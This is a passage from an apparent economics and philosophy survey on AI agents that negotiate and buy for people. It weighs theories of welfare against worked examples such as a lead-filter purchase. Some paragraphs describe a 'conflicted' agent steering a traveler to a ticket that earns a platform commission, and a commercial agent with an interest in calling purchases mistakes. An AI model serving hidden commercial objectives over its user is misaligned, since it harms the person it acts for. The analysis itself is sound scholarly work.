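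*Agentic Interactions* calls the skill behind these differences machine fluency, the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it effectively serves one's own objective. It also names a risk, specification hazard, which is the danger that an AI agent pursues something other than what the principal meant because her instructions left room for it. If she asks only for "the best deal possible", for example, the agent might take that to mean a quick and friendly one. In moral hazard, a long-standing concern in economics, a human agent slacks off because the principal can't see how hard the agent works. A well-designed bonus can help with that, but paying an AI agent a commission wouldn't help with specification hazard.

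It is harder to say how much of the variation reflects machine fluency. eLLMo attributes to it the roughly 83% that the measured characteristics leave unexplained, but this can't be right if only 73% of the variation is associated with individuals. Subtracting the 17% or so that those characteristics explain leaves about 56%, and even that must include skill at bargaining. Someone who tells her agent to open with a weak offer has a bad plan but has expressed it clearly. Others may have asked for a fair split because they like fair splits, regardless of what the bonus rewarded. They would count as poor instructors although their agents did what they wanted.

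In the flight example, a better prompt makes the traveler better off at nobody's expense. A fluent principal negotiating over the Camry gains only what the other side loses, except where better instructions prevent a deal from collapsing.

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this study and Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. The effect of changing the model also differed. Opus clearly outperformed Haiku in Project Deal, but Imas reports that changing the model made little difference to the car negotiations.

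The findings probably differ partly because the experiments varied different things. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that Imas and colleagues held the model fixed and varied the people writing the prompts. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people instead of having them write prompts, which may have reduced differences in the quality of their instructions. Anthropic then examined only one feature of those instructions, aggressiveness, and its estimate of the effect was imprecise. Aggressive sellers were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item (p = 0.43), but the data are consistent with anything from about eight points less likely to 18 points more likely.

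Aggression may also be a poor test of whether instructions matter. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. If tough agents win some concessions but scare off some partners, the average effect of toughness can be near zero even though instructions matter a great deal. Asking prices are instructions too, and in Project Deal they did affect what sellers got.

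### What the agent is maximizing

The traveler could have ended up with the wrong ticket for a reason unrelated to how she expressed herself. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a faithful agent is right about its user's preferences and earning ability and has no objective besides serving her. Delegation is misrepresentation when the agent has no other objective but is wrong about her preferences or earning ability. It is conflicted when the agent has another objective, such as increasing a platform's bookings, and a conflicted agent can also be wrong about its user.

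Applied to the flight, with a $150 commission on the long-layover ticket for the conflicted agent, the model gives these results:

| Delegation | What the agent minimizes | Ticket bought | Result for the traveler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and she dislikes waiting | Price plus $10 per hour of layover | $1,050 | Best available |
| Misrepresentation | Price alone | $900 | $120 worse than the best |
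| Conflicted | Price plus $10 per hour, minus the commission | $900 | $120 worse than the best |
| Faithful, and she welcomes the layover | Price, minus the value of the visit | $900 | Best available |

Three of these agents buy the same ticket at the same price. Someone who saw only the booking couldn't tell whether the traveler had lost $120 or gotten exactly what she wanted, or whether a loss came from a misunderstanding or a commission.

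Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for incomes. Suppose one worker can earn $50 an hour and another $25, and each would choose to work 40 hours a week, earning $2,000 and $1,000 respectively. If their agents instead schedule the first for 20 hours and the second for 80, the tax office still sees one income of $1,000 and one of $2,000, but both workers are worse off.

A tax rise that slightly reduces hours would also affect these workers differently. Someone already working the hours she prefers loses almost nothing from a small change. A cut would help the worker on 80 hours and hurt the one on 20. Zhang and colleagues show that two economies can have the same preferences, abilities and taxes, and even the same incomes and responses to taxation at a given income level, but differ in the welfare effects of those responses.

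They suggest auditing agents and asking people about their preferences to recover some of the missing information. An audit could uncover the commission on the long-layover ticket, but it couldn't show whether the agent was right about how much the traveler minds waiting. Her past bookings might show that, as Ellis and Huang's results suggest, but only if she made them herself. Once an agent has chosen her flights for a few years, her booking history includes the agent's errors.

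The model assumes that the user knows her own situation and chooses perfectly, so an agent with the same options can never do better for her than she would have done herself. An agent can still leave her better off by finding options she would have missed, even if it chooses among them imperfectly.

A real user may not, and an agent that relies on what she tells it can then carry out her mistake, as Maya's did. Suppose a worker believes she can earn $30 an hour in a new line of work, when she can really earn $20, and would choose to work 50 hours a week at $30. Her agent relies on her figure and signs her up for 50 hours. She expects $1,500 a week before tax and gets $1,000, even though the agent understood exactly how she weighs money against free time and acted only for her.

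## Whether getting what one prefers makes one better off

Suppose an agent knows exactly what its principal prefers and gets it for her. There are two main views of why this would be good for her. On the constitutive view, being better off consists in getting what one prefers, so an agent that knows her preferences knows what would make her better off. On the evidential view, her preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, and other evidence could outweigh them.

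### Versions of the constitutive view

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) distinguishes three versions of the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. On the actual-preference version, welfare depends on what a person prefers now, mistakes included. On the informed version, it depends on what she is able to prefer given accurate information and careful thought about her options. On the ideal version, it depends on what she would prefer with complete information and unlimited mental powers. The informed version also requires some consistency, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should prefer tea to cocoa. But it allows for gaps in her knowledge and a few inconsistencies, and how much she needs to know can vary with the choice she faces.

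None of these versions requires Maya to feel anything. If her water did contain lead and she wanted the lead gone, the filter would give her what she wanted even if she never noticed a difference. The constitutive view is attractive because it lets each person settle what is good for her. If she prefers her battered old bicycle to a new one, she is better off with the old one, and neither her agent nor an economist needs to know why.

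### Hausman and McPherson's argument

Hausman and McPherson are concerned with cost-benefit analysis, in which economists judge a policy partly by what people would pay for its effects. This seems to assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People's preferences are not always self-interested, so someone can prefer an option that is no better for her.
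2. Even self-interested people can have false beliefs, which may lead them to prefer what is worse for them.
3. Being better off therefore doesn't consist in getting what one prefers.
4. Economists don't need it to. They only need preferences to be good evidence of welfare, as they are when people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well.
5. In those circumstances, economists can rely on preferences without first settling what welfare is.

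People sometimes want things for others or want things because of a mistake. A supporter of the constitutive view can accept this and count only informed preferences, or only those that concern the person's own life. As Fumagalli points out, Hausman and McPherson agree that counting only informed preferences removes most of the difficulties. They still deny that preferring something could make it good for a person, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, reaches the same conclusion about preferences that are "informed, rational, and generally spruced up".

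Whether getting what one prefers makes one better off depends largely on what "preference" means. If a preference is a ranking of options by how much a person expects to benefit from them, then anyone whose expectations are correct prefers what is best for her, but only by definition. Economists normally use the word more broadly, for a ranking based on everything the person cares about, including other people and her moral commitments. The limit a principal gives her agent usually reflects a preference in this broader sense. It is the most she will pay, but her reasons for setting it may have little to do with her own welfare.

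### Whether the evidence is good enough

It is almost a truism that people tend to choose what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good at judging how. It is much harder to say how reliable their preferences are in practice. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts that preferences might be evidence of welfare even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. But Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence we have. Checking their reliability would require an independent way of telling how well off people are, and Hausman and McPherson had hoped to do without a theory of welfare that would supply one.

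Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* raises a related objection. Hausman's later version of the account has three conditions: the person has true beliefs about her options, she is a competent judge of what is good for her, and she is trying to benefit herself. Someone who meets all three will refuse a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who fails one might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic does, because she is too distressed to judge whether dying would be bad for her, or because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of other people's water is poisoned. An AI agent could prevent the first death by telling her what arsenic does, but in the last case she has no false belief to correct.

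To tell whether someone is a competent judge of her own good, we need some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. But if we can use a platitude to determine which option is better for someone, we don't need to look at her choices, and if no platitude applies, as with the choice between cotton and polyester for school uniforms, we can't use one to check that she is choosing well. Hersch suggests a charitable reading, on which we use platitudes to recognize the kinds of situation where people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations.

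Even on that reading, Hersch argues, Hausman's account supports other measures just as much. Surveys of life satisfaction, records of how people felt during the day, and figures such as life expectancy can all count as evidence of well-being, and the account gives no reason to favor people's choices when these measures disagree with them. A similar conflict arose in the chip-trading experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, where players most often preferred the adviser although only the delegate seemed to raise their earnings. Both the preference and the earnings are reasonable evidence of what was good for the players, and the evidential account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

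Preferences may still be good evidence of welfare despite these objections. Doctors also use imperfect tests that sometimes disagree, but they know enough about the disease to investigate which result is wrong. Hausman and McPherson, quoted by Hersch, say that if people can generally judge what is good for themselves and others, economists presumably can too. That seems fair for poisoned drinks, but it helps less where sensible people disagree about what makes a life go well.

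### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli defends the informed version of the constitutive view against five objections but concedes that the actual and ideal versions have serious problems.

One objection is that people don't have a consistent set of informed preferences to satisfy. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes behavioral economists for writing as if a perfectly rational chooser were hidden inside each of us. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it could do to her, so more information wouldn't settle whether her real preference was the one she had at dinner or the one she had the next morning.

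Fumagalli replies that the informed-preference view needs no hidden chooser. It sets conditions, such as accurate information about the options, and we can ask which of a person's preferences meet them without claiming anything about how her mind works. This seems right, but both of Mary's preferences may meet the conditions, in which case we can't use the view to determine whether the mousse was good for her.

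A second objection is that even if informed preferences exist, nobody can work out what they are from people's inconsistent choices. Fumagalli thinks choices are rarely that inconsistent. Economists can often rely on the choices that do fit together, and they have other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that show whether someone looked at an option, or factual questions that show whether she understood it. Where her choices still conflict, a range of values may be enough to judge whether she is better off. Suppose a shopper would pay anything from $40 to $55 for a lamp, depending on how the website displays it. If her agent buys it for $35, she gains whichever figure in the range we use, but if it pays $45, we can't say whether she gains.

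Two of the other objections concern the concept of preference. Some theorists use "preference" for a pattern of choices and others for a state of mind, and critics want supporters of the view to pick one. Fumagalli answers that different meanings suit different purposes. Other critics would replace preferences with the more basic desires behind them, or with measurements of brain activity. But theorists who rely on desires also have to specify which desires count, and brain measurements are hard to interpret because the same process can lead to good choices in one setting and bad ones in another.

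Hausman and McPherson raise the remaining objection, that a person's preferring something, even when informed, doesn't make it good for them. Fumagalli answers that most everyday cases are uncontroversial and that the controversial ones are difficult for every theory of welfare. The evidential view also has limits. Hausman concedes that people often don't meet its conditions, and when they don't, or when we can't tell whether they do, the view offers little guidance.

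Fumagalli makes a good case against treating the evidential view as an easy substitute, but a weaker one for the claim that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. He relies heavily on the point that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones, which someone who holds the evidential view would also expect. The point also seems to require a measure of the payoffs other than the preferences themselves, although Fumagalli might say that the payoffs are just the person's own goals.

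### Gifts, favors and principles

Fumagalli leaves supporters of informed preferences free to disagree about preferences that don't concern the person's own life. Agents will often have to act on such preferences. Suppose a test has found lead in the water of Maya's neighbor, and she tells her agent to send him a filter without revealing who paid for it. The agent buys one for $140. Maya has made no mistake and gets what she wanted, but she has $140 less and her own water hasn't changed.

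If every informed preference counts, Maya is better off for buying the filter. On the evidential view, the purchase is little evidence of her welfare, because she wasn't trying to benefit herself. A supporter of the constitutive view who counts only preferences about oneself could agree that she hasn't gained. But Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that this restriction excludes too much. If someone's dearest wish is for her team to win, the victory is surely good for her, even though the wish is about the team.

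Heathwood proposes distinguishing desires by how a person wants something instead of by what the desire is about. We have what Heathwood calls a behavioral desire for whatever we are disposed to try to get, so anyone who freely does something wanted to do it in this sense. Heathwood holds that we become better off only by satisfying a second kind of desire, which we have only for things that genuinely appeal to us. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees but with no interest in hearing them. An agent that turned on the radios for him would satisfy his behavioral desire, but it is hard to see how he would gain anything.

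The same distinction explains why generosity can be a sacrifice. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will take it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. A theory that counts behavioral desires implies that you did what was best for yourself, since you got the outcome you preferred. Heathwood's theory implies that you gave up something good for your friend's sake, because having the slice was what appealed to you. Real cases are often less clear, because if you would have enjoyed seeing your friend eat the slice and felt guilty eating it yourself, giving it away may have been in your own interest.

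Whether Maya gains from the gift depends on how much it pleases her that her neighbor has safe water, and on what else she could have done with $140. She may well be better off if she is delighted that he is safe, but she is probably worse off if she bought the filter only out of duty. Mark, who asked for a gentle agent in Project Deal, probably enjoyed helping his coworkers take up hobbies, so accepting a slightly lower price may not have been much of a sacrifice.

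People also buy on principle when nobody else benefits. A shopper might tell her agent never to use a certain retailer because of how it treats its staff. The agent pays $30 more elsewhere, and the retailer never notices the lost sale. If buying from that retailer would have disgusted her, avoiding it may be worth more than $30 to her. If she merely thinks the boycott is right and would have liked the cheaper product just as much, she is $30 worse off on Heathwood's theory.

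Hausman objects to a similar way of understanding preferences. If "preference" means what a person would like to do rather than what she thinks she should do, then acting on a moral commitment against her preferences always makes her worse off, which Hausman doubts. Heathwood can reply that people who really care about their principles tend to be drawn to acting on them and repelled by breaking them. But Heathwood does seem committed to saying that a person who does her duty without any enthusiasm gains nothing from it, which seems right, at least in the pizza case.

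Heathwood's theory is hard for an agent to apply because the limit a principal sets and her past choices show what she is disposed to pay for, which may not be what appeals to her. Heathwood admits that genuine attraction is harder to measure than such dispositions, but points out that a theory isn't more likely to be true because it makes welfare easy to measure. An agent might learn more by asking. A principal who would be thrilled to send her neighbor a filter can say so, though one who feels only a grudging sense of duty may say the same thing because it sounds better.

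Choosing can also make people feel guilty, proud or anxious, and Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that these feelings can make choices a misleading measure of welfare. Suppose a seller could get $15 from a coworker by holding out, but the guilt would be as bad for her as losing $5. Selling at $15 would leave her with the equivalent of $10, so she accepts $12. An agent that learned from this choice would also sell at $12. But if she would feel no guilt about a price her agent had negotiated, she would be $3 better off if the agent held out for $15. Bernheim and colleagues don't think that asking people how happy or satisfied they are solves the problem alone. They combine people's reports of how they feel with evidence from their choices.

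Even if Maya ends up worse off, buying the filter for her neighbor wasn't a bad deal, because she wanted him to have safe water and now he has it. An agent that refused to buy the filter because it did nothing for Maya would have failed her. But if a test counted only the principal's welfare, an agent could score well by talking her out of every present she didn't expect to enjoy giving.

The choice of view also affects how we add up gains across a market. If Mark forgoes $3 on a sale to be nice, his buyer is $3 better off. If getting what he prefers always makes Mark better off, his generosity benefits both of them. On the evidential view, he may have given away $3 without benefiting himself.

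### When the principal is misinformed

Maya buys a filter to benefit herself, but she is wrong about her water. On the simplest form of the actual-preference view, she gains, because she preferred the filter to her $140 and got it. The same reasoning gives a strange result in an example Hausman takes from *Hamlet*. Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She preferred drinking it to abstaining, so on this view the drink seems to have made her better off.

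A supporter of actual preferences can reply that Gertrude had a much stronger preference to live, which the wine frustrated. Fumagalli traces this reply to an earlier paper by Heathwood. It also applies to Maya, who had other uses for $140 and whose tap water was most likely already free of lead. But a supporter who says this no longer measures what Maya gained from buying the filter by her preference for it.

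Heathwood also doubts that missing information is always the problem. In another example, a smoker quits, spends a month fighting constant cravings, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. One could say that he would have kept smoking if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead thinks the month was bad for him because not smoking never appealed to him, however much he wanted to quit. Maya presumably found both safe water and peace of mind appealing. The filter probably didn't make her water any safer, but it may have given her some peace of mind.

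On the informed-preference view, we correct Maya's belief about the lead and leave her values as they are. If she had known that the chance of lead was only 5%, she would rather have kept her $140, so the purchase wasn't a gain.

On the evidential view, Maya's mistake means that her willingness to pay $140 is no longer good evidence that the filter benefits her. The mistake doesn't show that she lost, so we need other evidence, and the best available may be what she would prefer if she knew the facts. Hausman thinks mistakes like Gertrude's are easy to identify because, once we set the false belief aside, there is no doubt about what she wanted. Someone who holds the evidential view can therefore agree that the filter was a bad buy for Maya, but still accept evidence that even her corrected preference is a poor guide to her welfare.

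## Instructions that rest on a false belief

Maya wants the filter only because she thinks it will make her water safe, much as Norma wanted the yellow box only because she thought it held bananas. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, call such an option an instrument.

A false belief usually distorts only what a person wants as a means to something else, but it can also distort what she wants for its own sake. A collector may treasure a letter for itself because she thinks Darwin wrote it, and stop treasuring it once she learns it is a forgery. Bernheim also points out that if people ultimately want certain states of mind, every product is a means, and someone can be as wrong about how much she will enjoy a pear as about which box it is in.

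### What the filter is worth

If *q* is the chance that Maya's water contains lead, the filter is worth on average

$220 × *q* + $20 × (1 − *q*) = $20 + $200 × *q*.

She pays $140, so her surplus is $200 × *q* − $120. The result depends on which chance we use:

| Judged by | Chance of lead | Value of the filter | Maya's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own belief | 90% | $200 | +$60 |
| The available evidence | 5% | $30 | −$110 |
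| The outcome, if there is lead | 100% | $220 | +$80 |
| The outcome, if there is no lead | 0% | $20 | −$120 |

Her stated surplus is $60 and her corrected surplus is −$110. Both are *ex ante* figures and differ only in whose probabilities they use.

The purchase breaks even at a 60% chance of lead, so Maya didn't need to be very accurate to decide correctly. If the evidence had pointed to 65%, she would have been far too confident but still right to buy, with a corrected surplus of $10. Her error is costly because she put the chance above 60% when the evidence put it below.

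Better bargaining couldn't have rescued this deal. The seller would accept no less than $80 for a filter that, on the evidence, is worth $30 to Maya, so handing it over destroys $50 of value at any price. If her agent had got the price down to $80, she would have borne that whole loss herself. (The seller has no view about Maya's pipes. Deals that happen only because the two sides disagree about the facts are harder to add up.)

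People who are confident in a false belief see little reason to check it. Maya would have turned down a $15 kit that detected lead without error. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that the test would save her from losing $120, so she values it at $12. Given the evidence, the chance is 95%, which makes the test worth $114.

### Mistakes and luck

If the evidence had pointed to a 70% chance of lead and Maya had believed it, the filter would have been worth $160 to her, and buying it for $140 would have been sensible. If there then turned out to be no lead, she would have been $120 worse off without having made a mistake. In the actual case, there is a 5% chance that her water contains lead. If it does, she comes out $80 ahead on a purchase she had no good reason to make.

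The stated surplus is the weakest guide to whether Maya gained, because it would be $60 whatever was in her pipes. The *ex post* figure is a better guide, because if there is lead, she really is better off with the filter. But nobody may ever find out whether there is lead, and nobody could have used the figure when deciding whether to buy. It would also give an agent full credit for a reckless purchase that happened to turn out well.

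The corrected surplus should therefore decide whether the deal counts as a gain, at least until the outcome is known. It is also the best available forecast of the outcome. If the evidence is sound, about 50 of every thousand buyers in Maya's position have lead in their water and gain $80 each, while the other 950 lose $120 each. The thousand buyers together lose $110,000, an average of $110 each. Adding up their stated surpluses would have shown a gain of $60,000.

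Regret alone doesn't show whether someone made a mistake or had bad luck, and Bernheim warns that relying on it arbitrarily favors the person's later view of the choice over the earlier one. When Norma opens the yellow box and finds pears, she might say she wishes she had picked the apples. That doesn't show that she misunderstood anything, because she may just see things differently now. If she says she had forgotten about the pears and was expecting bananas, we know what her mistake was. Similarly, Maya's regret after a clean test wouldn't show that she had made a mistake, unless she added that she had never opened the water company's letter about replacing the lead pipes.

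A purchase based on a false belief can also be justified by the evidence. If the filter had cost $25, Maya would have been right to buy it even at a 5% chance of lead, and Bernheim would call this the right decision for the wrong reason. Or suppose there is an 80% chance that her water contains arsenic, which Maya has never thought about. If the filter removes arsenic, and this is worth as much to her as removing lead, then the filter is worth $180 even if we ignore the lead, and she gains $40 by paying $140. An agent that corrected only her belief about lead would talk her out of a good purchase.

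Ambuehl and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for public policy. People who overestimate the calories in their food may eat even more once they see accurate labels. The researchers recommend addressing each error as if others will deal with the rest, much as engineers designing a rocket's guidance system assume that another team will make the engines work. This is reasonable when there are other teams. Maya has only one agent, so her agent ought to look for other contaminants before it dismisses the filter.

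It also matters who has the evidence, because Bernheim counts a belief as a misunderstanding when it conflicts with information available to the person who chooses. If the water company's letter is lying unopened in Maya's kitchen, she has misunderstood her options. If the only test results are in a database that her agent can read but she has never heard of, she hasn't, though the filter is just as poor a buy. For a deal made through an agent, it seems fair to count any information that either the person or the agent could readily have found, since people use agents partly for their access to information.

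### What the belief is about

An agent can make up for some of its principal's false beliefs by getting a good price. A buyer who would get $200 worth of use from a lamp may think that such lamps sell for $180 and set that as her limit. If her agent buys one for $140, her error costs her nothing. Likewise, a seller who would accept $20 for a vase, not realizing that collectors pay $300, loses nothing if her agent sells it to a collector for $300. This works only if the agent bargains just as hard when the limit is generous, and the agents tested by Zhu, Sun and colleagues often didn't.

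Underestimates of the price are harder to fix than overestimates. If the buyer thinks that lamps sell for $90 and sets a limit of $100, but they actually sell for more than $100, the agent will come back with nothing and she will miss a gain of $60. The agent can pay less than her limit, but it can't pay more without asking her.

An agent generally has more room to correct a principal's mistake about means, such as which product to buy, when the principal has told it what she is trying to achieve. Maya might be right about the lead but wrong in thinking that a certain filter model removes it. If she has asked for "a filter that removes lead", her agent can pick a different model and still follow her instruction, but if she has named the model, the agent can follow her instruction only by defeating its purpose.

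Maya's actual error is believing that she needs a filter. Because she told her agent to buy one, it can't correct that error by choosing a different filter. If she had asked it to make sure her water was safe, it could have bought the $15 test.

Other people also spend heavily on water because they fear what is in it. *Risk Perceptions of Arsenic in Tap Water and Consumption of Bottled Water* finds that people spend more on bottled water the riskier they think their tap water is. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports on a survey about a chemical in plastic bottles, a herbicide and traces of medicines. People were willing to pay inordinate amounts to reduce these risks even when they were unsure whether they faced them. Some may have been misinformed, but others may just have hated not knowing, and an agent should not try to correct that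 preference.

Sometimes nobody can talk a person out of a false belief. *Trouble in Happyville*, by Portney, asks readers to imagine being the official responsible for the environment in a town of 1,000 adults with a water supply problem. In *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009), the citizens wrongly believe that their water is contaminated. An official who acts on the citizens' beliefs may pay to clean it, but, more surprisingly, an official who acts on his own beliefs may do so too.

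Something similar can happen with Maya, because her fear also affects what she would do without a filter. Suppose nothing will persuade her to drink unfiltered tap water, and she would otherwise spend $180 a year on bottled water. A $140 filter that lasts a year and makes tap water as pleasant to drink as bottled water then saves her $40, whether or not the tap water contains lead. The $110 loss comes from comparing the filter with unfiltered tap water, which is the right comparison only if she would otherwise drink it.

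People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. Someone may buy a house far from her office because she expects to get used to the drive. Bernheim suggests that researchers could use commuters' reports of how they feel to estimate where people would choose to live if they correctly predicted their feelings about the commute. An agent could pass such findings on to a house hunter. But it would have less reason to think her mistaken than in the lead example, because she knows things about herself that an average leaves out, and she may enjoy an hour alone in the car.

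Finally, a principal may be wrong about how her agent works. She might give it a loose instruction and a high limit because she expects it to compare every shop, when it actually takes the first acceptable offer, as some agents seemed to do in *Magentic Marketplace*. Most people can't easily find this out themselves, judging by how poorly Ellis and Huang's subjects chose between agents. The agent's developer is much better placed to know, and can either tell the principal or build an agent that does what she expects.

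### Leaving out misinformed choices

The corrected surplus uses what Maya would pay if she knew the odds. But she actually chose to buy, so preferring the hypothetical choice to the real one needs a justification. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) offers one that makes no claims about true preferences hidden behind people's choices.

They say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. More exactly, let *X* be a set of options and *d* the conditions under which she chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be what she is willing to pick, and let *G* be the collection of choice situations that count as evidence of her welfare. Then

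*x* *P*\* *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any situation (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

When a person's choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the options. A shopper might take strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavor, but buy nothing when there are thirty. We then can't say whether she is better off with the jam.

An attraction of the criterion is that its rankings never form a cycle, even when the person's choices do. Someone might pick *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, but pick *a* when all three are available. She never picks *b* when she could have *a*, or *c* when she could have *b*, so the criterion ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. It doesn't rank *a* against *c*, because she has picked each of them when the other was available. That leaves *a* as the only option she can't improve on.

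The criterion also never overrules a choice that counts, which is a problem in Maya's case. If her purchase counts, keeping the $140 can't be unambiguously better for her, however strong the evidence about her pipes. Suppose she then reads the water company's letter and turns down the same filter at the same price. If both choices count, they conflict, and we can't tell which option is better for her. If we leave out the purchase, keeping her money is unambiguously better. The verdict on her deal therefore depends on whether we may leave out the choice she made while misinformed.

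Bernheim and Rangel think we may disregard a choice if the person misperceived her options, whether because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something, forecast badly or was slow to learn from experience. They imagine someone who chooses one option after hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we discover that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the first choice. We can decide this without judging which option is better for him.

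Bernheim later sets two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person's understanding of her options or their consequences must conflict with the information available to her. She must also have had another option that she would have picked if she had understood. Maya's purchase meets both conditions if she had the letter and would have kept her money after reading it.

This approach can work even when nobody knows the true odds. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma will pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She recalls passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she passed 90%. After a reminder, she will pay $80. If the security had cost $70, her faulty memory would have led her to refuse it and lose $10 of value. We can calculate this loss without knowing her chance of passing, though we have to assume that she isn't misremembering anything else.

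How much weight a misinformed choice loses depends on why choices deserve weight. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) mentions several possible reasons, including that choices are a good guide to well-being and that they deserve respect simply as choices. If choices matter as a guide, there is little reason to consult a misinformed one. If they deserve respect in themselves, Maya's agent may still have some reason to obey her decision to buy, but that wouldn't make the filter worth any more to her.

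### What misunderstanding costs

Ambuehl and colleagues measured the cost of misunderstanding in choices involving compound interest. They offered online workers in the United States ten future payments of between $12 and $20 and described each payment in two ways. For example, they might describe a payment as a plain promise of $20 in 36 days and as the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, which comes to about $20. The subjects chose between each payment and various sums now, which showed how much they valued it. The researchers didn't tell them that the descriptions were equivalent.

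A subject might value the plain promise at $15 and the investment at $12. If the payment is really worth $15 to her, she will wrongly refuse the investment at any price between $12 and $15, and could miss a gain of up to $3. If she instead valued the investment at $18, she could overpay by up to $3. The gap between the two valuations is therefore the most her misunderstanding could cost her.

Among subjects given no lesson on compound interest, the gap averaged 24.4 cents per dollar of future payment in one experiment and 25.7 cents in another. These are large errors, although at most prices they would cost a buyer less than the full gap, or nothing. Part of the gap may be inconsistency, since people often answer the same question differently when asked twice.

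The researchers then tested whether teaching helps. In the first experiment, a video lesson raised scores on a test about compound interest from 39% to 68%. Most people undervalue compound interest, and the video raised the average valuation of the investments from 59 to 73 cents per dollar. But the gap fell only to 22.9 cents, because the video also raised the valuations of people who already valued the investments too highly. In the second experiment, the lesson included practice questions with feedback, and the gap fell to 18.6 cents, a reduction of more than a quarter.

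The researchers also tried a video that kept the stirring anecdotes and a remark attributed to Einstein but left out a useful rule for doing the calculation. Subjects who watched it did only slightly better on the test than those who had no lesson, but their gap was 19.8 cents, smaller than with the full video. This is awkward for the method, because a pep talk seems able to reduce people's errors without teaching them much, if it happens to push most of them in the right direction. An agent that frightened Maya out of buying the filter would likewise have saved her money without teaching her much.

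The method could be adapted to estimate Maya's corrected surplus. Her agent would ask how much she would pay for better-tasting water and a 5% chance of being protected from lead, without mentioning her own pipes. If she said $30, she would have given her corrected valuation herself. But someone would still have to estimate the 5% chance accurately, which is much harder than calculating compound interest.

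### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A rule that lets an economist, or an agent, disregard any choice that looks mistaken would be easy to abuse, so Bernheim asks for evidence of the misunderstanding itself. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. People surveyed as they left the shop knew about the tax, which counts against the obvious explanation that shoppers forget it when it isn't on the tag. Perhaps the new tags made them think about handing money to the government, which they dislike. Bernheim concludes that the study shows a conflict between choices without proving that either was a mistake.

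Bernheim and Rangel are less strict when reasonable people would agree that someone probably misunderstood. They would provisionally exclude such a choice as suspect and let anyone who doubts this check whether restoring it changes the conclusion. Restoring Maya's choice changes the conclusion from a loss to no verdict, so her agent would need good evidence about both her water and what she knew.

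Liscow and Markovits don't trust experts to make these judgments alone, arguing that behavioral economists often rely on unstated assumptions about what is good for people and risk passing off their own preferences as findings. They would instead show representative groups of ordinary people the evidence, including evidence of those people's own biases, and let them decide. Such a panel might help decide whether someone who buys a house far from work is making a mistake or has unusual priorities, though it would be no help in finding out whether there is lead in a pipe.

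An AI agent raises a further worry because the expert is then a commercial product. A company that earns a commission on bottled water would have an interest in its agent classifying filter purchases as mistakes. Bernheim's second condition offers some protection, because a purchase is a mistake only if Maya would have chosen differently with a correct understanding. The agent can supply the facts about her water, but her choice determines whether the purchase was a mistake. If the agent only predicts what she would choose, she has to trust its prediction as well as its facts.

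## Deals that both sides want because they disagree about the facts

The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson once disagreed about what was inside a pillow. As Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) tell the story in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Stiglitz was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was artificial. They bet $100 on it. To settle the bet they had to cut the pillow open, and they shared the $50 cost of replacing it. Each of them expected to gain

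0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 − $25 = $55.

Added together, their expected gains came to $110. But whoever was right, $100 would pass from one to the other, and the two of them would be $50 poorer for certain. Nobody had forced or deceived either of them. (They may have thought the fun was worth $50, which we could find out by asking them.)

We needed evidence about Maya's water to show that she had made a mistake, but we know without any evidence about the pillow that Stiglitz and Wilson can't both be right to expect a gain. So when two sides agree to a deal because their beliefs conflict, their agreement is weaker evidence that both gain from it.

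### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. According to the Pareto principle, society should favor any such change. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle ignores people's reasons for their preferences. Mongin calls unanimity "spurious" when people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons.

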